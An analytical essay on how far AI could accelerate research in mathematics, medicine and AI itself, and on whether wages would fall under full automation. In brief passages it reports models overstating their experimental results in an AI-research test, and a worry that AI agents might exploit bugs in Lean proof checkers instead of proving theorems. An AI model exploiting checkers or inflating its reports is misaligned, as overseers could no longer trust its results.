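Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would be 2.25 times as fast. Machine tasks would no longer slow research down, which gives a factor of 1.5, and the third of the budget that used to pay for them could go to human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

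Research can go much faster if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Jones's formula gives these upper limits, all for infinitely good machines:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 100% | No limit |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI does about half of the human tasks, however clever it is. Once it does 80% of them, machines ten times as productive as today's would be enough. These figures are for the initial rate of progress on a fixed budget, and the gain would shrink later if ideas got harder to find.

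HLMI belongs in the last row by definition, but "no limit" there also assumes infinitely good microscopes and accelerators. Suppose instead that AI did all the thinking and handling at no cost, but could not improve the physical equipment, which made up a sixth of today's spending. The same formula then gives a ceiling of 36, which would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. But the formula also assumes that money can always buy more experimental output, and a research budget can pay for a second trial more easily than for a shorter one.

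### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to everything an economy produces. (Charles Jones also devised the equation for ideas.) They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and assume that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than in the formula above.

They begin with extreme cases. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if machines did all of that work with infinite productivity, total output would rise by at most 2% on their assumptions. If machines did half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy, output would rise by 18%. The 18% figure depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another. With the exponent of −1 used above, the gain is 50%, and with somewhat easier substitution, output more than triples.

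In their simulations, machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second case, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

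To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines have improved faster than people by only 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, so the slow forecast is very uncertain.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. This disagreement is about timing, since Jones also writes, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth speeds up once machines have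 taken over the vast majority of weak links. Under HLMI, machines would have taken over every weak link that consists of work.

A modest acceleration would also matter in the long run. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as now, rather than about 15 times.

### What a drug has to go through

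Waiting for a patient's body to respond isn't work, so no machine can take it over. This is why medicine is the hardest case for people who expect a great speed-up. Before a company can sell a drug, it normally has to get through four stages:

| Stage | People involved | Purpose | Usual length | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100, often healthy | Find a safe dose | Months | 52% |
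| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs that it works | Up to 2 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 patients or more | Show that it works, and find rarer side effects | 1–4 years | 58% |
| Review | Regulators | Weigh the evidence | About a year | 91% |

The pass rates come from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body. Multiplying them gives the report's overall success rate of 7.9%, which ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) quotes. Other methods give somewhat higher rates, such as the 13.8% from a study of more than 21,000 compounds that deepphenotype cites in *Sources & Evidence*. By either estimate, more than eight in ten drugs that companies start testing on people fail.

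Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is certain to work, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and follow up with them.

Recruitment is slow because each hospital sees only a few suitable patients. If a trial needs 1,000 people and each of its ten hospitals finds four a month, recruitment takes 25 months. AI can search medical records for candidates, and a richer sponsor can add hospitals, so recruitment could become much faster.

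The other delay comes from waiting for the endpoint, the result that a trial measures. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, where the endpoint is the number of fractures. In a hypothetical trial, 5,000 women take a new drug and 5,000 take an old one, and 1% of those on the old drug break a bone each year. If the new drug prevents a fifth of these fractures, there are 50 fractures on the old drug and 40 on the new one after one year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After four years there are 200 and 160, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Real phase III trials in osteoporosis enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

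Osteoporosis is also a test of what better drug candidates can achieve. Researchers can study it in rats without ovaries, an unusually good animal model, and 83.7% of phase III trials for the disease succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because proving that a drug works costs so much. Teslo concludes that if AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, money will go to diseases with trials that give results quickly. Investors already behave this way. In a 2015 study she cites, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours.

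Better candidates would still greatly increase the number of approved drugs. Today companies need to start about 630 drugs in phase I to get 50 approvals. If 80% succeeded, the same 630 would yield about 500. Far fewer drugs would drop out before phase III, however, so companies would have to run several times as many phase III trials, which need the most patients.

### Better tools and dearer drugs

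The history of drug development gives another reason for caution. In 2012 the biotechnologist Jack Scannell described a trend he called Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. As Teslo summarises it in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. That is roughly a hundredfold increase over sixty years.

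Researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period. Markov Bio estimates that the price of reading a billion letters of DNA fell from about $100 in 2010 to nearly $1 in 2022, with no matching acceleration in medicine. A DNA sequencer does only one task, and Benjamin Jones's figures show why improving a single task would achieve little. AI could turn out to be another tool of this kind, but Eroom's law is weak evidence about a machine that did every researcher's job.

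Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who host a podcast on medical innovation, describe two groups who rarely talk to each other. One group, common in San Francisco, expects hundreds of millions of AI scientists to work out the fewest experiments needed to prevent most illness. The other, which includes many people who have developed drugs, points to obstacles outside discovery. Dattani and Trefethen list side effects, the cost of trials, the difficulty of manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to get drugs to patients.

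One of their own examples supports the first group. In the 1990s researchers tested a drug called xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease and noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so the work stopped. Researchers later realised they could combine it with a second drug, trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain. US regulators approved the pair for schizophrenia in 2024. Trials took up some of those three decades, but for much of the time nobody was pursuing the right idea. An AI that had read all the literature might have suggested the combination years earlier.

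### Ways to shorten trials

**Stronger drugs.** A drug with a bigger effect can be shown to work sooner, though Teslo treats a drug's quality and a trial's speed as largely independent. If the new osteoporosis drug prevented four-fifths of fractures instead of one-fifth, there would be 50 fractures in the comparison group and 10 in the drug group after one year, a difference too large to put down to chance. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that sponsors can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Safety sets a separate limit. To be fairly sure of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug, and it must follow them for five years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear.

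A **surrogate endpoint** is a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about and can replace it in a trial, as bone density can for fractures. Surrogates could help most with the diseases of old age. Cancer, heart disease and neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's typically develop for about two decades before symptoms appear (Topol, 2026, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*). A blood test called p-tau217 can now show the risk of Alzheimer's many years ahead and may also show whether a treatment is reducing it. If regulators accepted such a test as a surrogate, a prevention trial might take a few years instead of well over a decade.

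Surrogates can mislead, however. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A trial later found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Checking a surrogate therefore requires trials that measure the outcome itself, and it also requires cooperation. Teslo reports that qualifying bone density as an endpoint took 12 years, mainly because the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque.

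**Lighter regulation.** In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can start about twice as fast as in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews the plans. She wants the FDA to adopt a similar system for most first tests in people. This wouldn't change phase III, but it would give AI developers human data sooner. They need that data because results from animals often don't carry over to people.

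*Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the biggest barrier is an economy too small to support transformative medicine. A world ten times as rich could pay for far more trials at once, but it would not have ten times as many patients, so trials for rare diseases would soon run short.

The Covid vaccines show how much faster testing can go when companies, regulators and governments all make speed a priority. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial of a similar vaccine in late July, with about 44,000 participants, and US regulators authorised that vaccine in December. Companies overlapped the trial phases, regulators reviewed the data as they arrived, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines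 worked.

These steps would work for other drugs too. But the Covid trials also got results quickly because the virus was spreading so widely that 170 participants fell ill within months, 162 of them on the placebo. Trials of a drug against ageing would not have this advantage. Even in this emergency, with the design finished in days, testing took most of a year.

Within ten years of HLMI, a great many new treatments seem possible for infections and many cancers, if governments reform trials and pay for them. The prediction that people will soon live to 150 has much less support. Regulators accept no surrogate endpoint for lifespan, and developing one would mean following people for a long time.

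### Where AI-designed drugs stand

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug developed with generative AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a phase 2a trial, a small early test of whether a drug works, with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo had lost 20 millilitres. The gain is encouraging because patients with the disease normally get worse. But the groups were small, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and the trial mainly tested safety.

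McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported in July that the drug was moving to phase III, the last stage of trials. On 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. The company took only about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a drug candidate, but nearly five years passed between the first dose in a volunteer, in late 2021, and the start of phase III. If AI had found the molecule overnight, patients would have received the drug about a year and a half sooner.

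Other results are mixed. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which its inventors found with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in phase III trials in late 2025. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its most advanced drug the same year after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that no drug labelled as discovered by AI has yet reached the market.

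Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* quotes one researcher who sees gains so far in speed and safety but not in how well the drugs work, and another who thinks AI might in some cases cut development from ten years to nine. Too few drugs have been developed with AI to support a firm conclusion. Companies also chose most of them years ago, using much weaker AI than today's, so they are poor evidence about HLMI. They are better evidence about trials, which have taken years for these drugs, as they do for others.

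### From mathematics to medicine

Jones expects the effects of AI to differ greatly between fields, depending on how much of the research is experimental. Suppose AI did everything except the physical experiments, instantly and for free. By his formula, if experiments made up 60% of a field's research spending, the field could move at most 2.8 times as fast. The limit would be 25 times as fast at 20%, and 400 times at 5%. These shares are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones properly.

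| Field | How researchers test an idea | Time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check the proof | Seconds by computer, or months by hand |
| Software | Run the program | Seconds to weeks |
| Materials | Make a sample and use it | Days to years |
| Medicine | Treat patients and wait | Months to decades |

Mathematics relies more on thinking alone than any other field, and AI has already settled some of its famous open problems. Software is similar as long as a computer can check whether a program works. AI research is only partly like this, because testing an idea may mean training a large model for weeks on expensive chips.

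In materials science, AI can propose new crystals far faster than laboratories can make them, and some tests can't be rushed. If a battery takes four hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take more than five months. But a laboratory can test thousands of batteries side by side, and robots could do most of the handling. Medical trials have to recruit patients and get their consent, so materials science would probably speed up more than medicine.

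*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) suggests that one could draw a pie chart for any scientific problem, with slices for deep insight, routine labour, experiments and other obstacles. Two problems in the same field can have very different charts. A cheap drug that doctors already prescribe needs little new safety testing before a trial against a second disease, so the main obstacle may be thinking of the idea, whereas most of the chart for a drug against ageing is time spent waiting.

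Fast progress in some fields also can't fully make up for slow progress in others. Benjamin Jones points out that the failure of any one of many organs can end a life. By a common estimate, a cure for cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people it saved would die of something else. Large gains in lifespan therefore require progress against nearly all the major diseases, including those with the slowest trials.

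## What AI has added to research so far

If experiments are the main thing that slows research down, AI should make the most difference in fields that don't need them. This happened in 2026, when AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In most other sciences, its clearest effect so far has been to save people time.

### Four famous problems

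| Problem | Open since | Who solved it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | A mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, 20 November |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | An OpenAI model, 20 May |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Late 1960s | An OpenAI model, 24 November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Anthropic and OpenAI models separately, 23 November |

The **Riemann hypothesis** concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts about 78,630 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. Mathematicians usually state it differently, as the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line.

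In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a research version of Claude that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, this allows an error of about 10^21, while the hypothesis allows only about 10^12. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude.

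Hardly anyone expected an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of them by the end of the year.

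**Matrix multiplication** means combining two tables of numbers into a third. Computers do this constantly, for instance when running an AI model. With the method students learn, doubling the width of two square tables multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies it by only seven, and decades of refinement brought this down to about 5.2. Many experts expected the final figure to be four. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that multiplying two tables would then take hardly longer than writing them down. The true figure is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. OpenAI published the faster method in October and the proof that no method can beat it in November.

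The second part surprised specialists more. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. He titled his post about it *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026). The practical value is less certain, because the exponent describes what happens as tables grow without limit, and the new method may not be faster at the sizes people use.

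**VP ≠ VNP** concerns two sums calculated from a square table of numbers. Each sum uses every product that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion products, but the subtractions allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the two proofs show that he was right.

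The proofs still leave a wide gap between the number of steps they show to be necessary and the number the best known method takes. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the proofs rule out any method whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the table's width. The best known method takes about 2^n steps for a table of width n.

The **unit distance conjecture**, the easiest of the four to picture, concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly the same distance apart. In a 10-by-10 grid of points spaced one inch apart, 180 pairs are exactly an inch apart, a little under two pairs for each point. Other arrangements have more pairs per point, but Paul Erdős conjectured that this number can grow only extremely slowly as one adds points. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved this. The exact result, according to the blog Computational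 Complexity (2026), is that there are larger and larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

This was the first of the four and the least deep. The model found a counterexample by applying known tools in a new place. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts said that proving Erdős right would have been much richer, because such a proof usually needs new ideas that are useful elsewhere.

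### How much the machines did alone

HLMI has to work without human help, so it matters how much help these systems had. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so their work is better evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what the AI could do alone.

OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems, is better evidence on that point. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that most of the results came from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this computing cost between $100 and $1,000.

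OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Paying a mathematician for the months or years that such a problem might take would cost far more. On some open problems, AI therefore already meets the standard that HLMI would meet on every task.

Mathematicians had already found the 4,000 problems and judged them worth solving, which takes years of experience. The release therefore doesn't show whether a machine could choose good questions itself.

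Publicly available models have also produced such results. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the shortest network that connects a set of points, such as the least cable needed to link a group of towns. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, and checked and simplified the result themselves. Aaronson's wife, also a complexity theorist, had once worked on the same problem for about two years.

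### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, and often now without another mathematician. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and an ordinary written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could have refereed.

Volunteers checked it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

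- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and not an easier one with a similar name.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

The last check matters because AI has also become good at finding bugs in the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but wrote a new checker, which was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis and comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

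When results are easy to check, failed attempts also matter little. OpenAI could throw away more than 3,600 of them, but a drug company can't try 4,000 drugs on patients and keep the few hundred that work. Developers can use the same checks in training, where a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed.

Williams thinks the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The 2026 results can't settle this, but they make it hard to argue that today's AI only repeats what people have already written, since nobody had written these proofs.

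### The output of a whole field

A few famous successes could hide an otherwise ordinary year, so a count across a whole field would be better evidence. Mathematics now has something close to one. Leech and colleagues report that in the October release, OpenAI claimed solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, or 18% of the list in one day. Of the 372 problems in the release, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

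The change from the year before is large. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a 2025 project in which mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36. An expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

But a problem can be solved without mathematicians understanding the proof. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs were understood by any human yet. His wife had worked for years towards proving that conjecture, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Gasarch (2026), in *AI,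 Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to produce clear versions of the results eventually, but slowly. Some people are quicker, such as Shpilka (2026), who published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* after three weeks.

Human understanding may become the new bottleneck for mathematicians, but it need not limit AI. Leech and colleagues point out that the October proof about equations with fractional solutions relies on two other results from the same release, and that four other papers in it cite the x^(7/8) result. None of these papers had to wait for a person to read the earlier work. Where a computer can check the results, AI can therefore build on its own work much faster than people can follow it.

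Other sciences have no comparable count. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them, while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of subjects. That could make each scientist look more productive without speeding up the field as much. The study also predates the current systems. A well-known study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers seemed to show large gains in a company's materials laboratory, but MIT, where he was a student, later said that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

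### Seven hours a week

Scientists in general now use AI much more. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and the average reported time saving was nearly seven hours a week. At that rate, a scientist who works 45 hours a week could do the same work in about 38. Using the saved time for more research of the same kind would raise output by about 18%. That gain is useful but far smaller than the tenfold increase needed for the compressed century that Amodei predicts.

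The survey also covered hypotheses that scientists have thought of but not yet tested. About 41% of respondents said this backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

The weak-link argument predicts a growing backlog of untested ideas, but research can still speed up while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test all of them. With AI, it has 20 and tests 15. Its backlog grows by five ideas a month, but it tests 50% more ideas than before. To find out whether this is happening, someone would have to count the tests and their results.

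### Diagnosing patients

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, as a doctor does with a new patient.

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
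|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The results on the emergency cases matter more, because the journal's cases are unusual puzzles that a generalist would often refer to a specialist. The study shows that AI can answer exam questions and also decide what to find out next. The cases were simulated and nobody received treatment, so the study does not show that patients would recover more often.

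Diagnosis is also a different task from discovery. Each case already had a known diagnosis to score the answers against, and a simulated test result can come back at once. A researcher looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease has no list of correct answers and may wait years for a result. The diagnosis scores are therefore strong evidence that AI can do an important part of a doctor's job, but they only weakly support the idea that it will find new treatments quickly.

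### AI research itself

Faster AI research matters more than faster research in any other field, because better AI could speed up the rest. The evidence on how much AI has contributed to AI research so far seems contradictory.

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

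Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

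Two tests had less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

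These findings can all be true because the share of the work AI does is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did the 26% of the work it leads instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast could still be right, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. Both figures are far below the 45-fold increase in code. Researchers also have to decide what to try and wait while expensive chips run the experiments, and more code doesn't shorten either step much.

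Google DeepMind's two statements don't have to conflict either. If each advance in AI is harder to find than the last, as the equation for ideas suggests, progress should slow unless something makes up for it. AI's help could have kept the pace steady, making it a major factor in the gains without any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking nearly two months after the report, and the companies' models had improved in the meantime.

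The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI agents can build and run an experiment that someone describes to them, but are much worse at finding a good idea and at judging whether it worked. AI can nonetheless help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably because proofs are easier to check. Lean rejects a false step at once, however confidently a model states it. A training experiment takes hours or weeks, costs money and often has an ambiguous result, so a model that overstates its findings can mislead itself.

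These tests also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

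## Whether human wages would fall

The argument that people will lose political power begins with machines taking away their economic role. Machines have been taking over work for more than two hundred years, yet wages have risen many times over. Economists disagree about whether machines that can do everything would break this pattern.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

Suppose a carpenter takes ten hours to make a chair, eight to cut and shape the wood and two to fit the parts together. He sells it for $100, so he earns $10 an hour if the wood is free. Then a machine starts doing the cutting and shaping at almost no cost. He can now finish five chairs in ten hours, and even if competition pushes the price down to $40, he earns $20 an hour.

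The carpenter's pay doubles because the chairs still can't be made without him. His customers save $60 on each chair, and spending that money creates work for other people. Some of that work is new, such as repairing chair-making machines. If people don't want five times as many chairs, some carpenters will have to change jobs and may earn less, but other jobs are available.

Suppose the machine also learns to fit the parts together and makes a whole chair for $5. A carpenter who works by hand still needs ten hours per chair and can't charge more than $5, so he earns at most 50 cents an hour. With HLMI, he would face much the same situation in every other trade.

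New kinds of work would not help workers much. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks so small that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. For example, the new job of writing instructions for AI systems consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. Machines that could do all the small tasks could therefore do any new job as soon as it appeared.

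### What comparative advantage guarantees

People could probably still find some work because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Two parties can gain by dividing up the work even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time.

Suppose an AI chip can write 20 reports or answer 40 phone calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer ten calls. The chip is faster at both, but in the time it takes to answer one call, the chip could write half a report and the person only a tenth of one. If the person answers ten calls, the chip has an extra quarter of an hour to write five more reports. The chip's owner therefore gains by paying the person something to answer them.

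If a person takes an hour to do what a chip does in 15 minutes, the chip's owner won't pay more for that hour than 15 minutes of the chip's time is worth. If chips rent for $40 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $4, the person can earn at most $1 an hour, despite working just as well as before.

Comparative advantage thus means that somebody would hire the person at some wage, but that wage may be too low to buy enough food or below the legal minimum. The argument also assumes that employing people costs nothing beyond their wages. A factory built for robots might have to add heating, lighting and safety rails for a single human worker, who might then not be worth hiring even for free.

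### The price of computing as a limit on pay

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what this reasoning implies for a whole economy. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit.

He distinguishes work that the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work that it can grow without, such as hospitality. Machines eventually take part in all the essential work, because the number of people stays the same while computing grows, and any essential task that only people did would hold back everything else. This is true even though Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage might seem to suggest that people should keep some of that work for themselves.

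If all work is essential, output in the long run is

Y = A · (Q + H)

- **Q** is the computing power of all the machines.
- **H** is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers.
- **A** is how much output a unit of computing power produces.

A worker then earns A times the computing power needed to replace that worker. As Q grows, pay stays the same, but the labour share, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. People who do non-essential work that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise somebody would automate the work.

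By Restrepo's figures, a human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, so eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10^25. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21, so it would have to grow 80,000-fold to match that minimum. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the computing power that runs AI models, this would take about 12 years, and the labour share would then be 50%. Five years later it would be 1%. These estimates assume that a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same job, and nobody knows whether it does.

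Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before the machines arrived. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, trade only with one another and earn their old wages. Individual workers could still lose, because the argument concerns total pay.

But the zone would need land and energy, and the AI companies outside would want them too. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such things are scarce, though he expects AI to help increase their supply.

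### When automation outruns investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall before machines can do every task. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, and people move to those that remain. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. One unit can replace one worker at any task that machines can do.

People are scarce as long as there is enough capital to do all the automated tasks. But once machines can do more than 82% of tasks (4.6 divided by 5.6), there aren't enough machines to do all of those tasks, so some people have to do work that a machine could do. Those people can earn only what a unit of capital earns, and competition for the jobs machines can't do brings everyone else's pay down to the same level. If nobody has built more capital by then, output is 31% higher than at the start and the wage is 64% lower.

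More investment delays this. With 99 units of capital per worker, people stay scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that workers can lose it even if full automation never comes. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
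|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows 2% a year |
| Baseline | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

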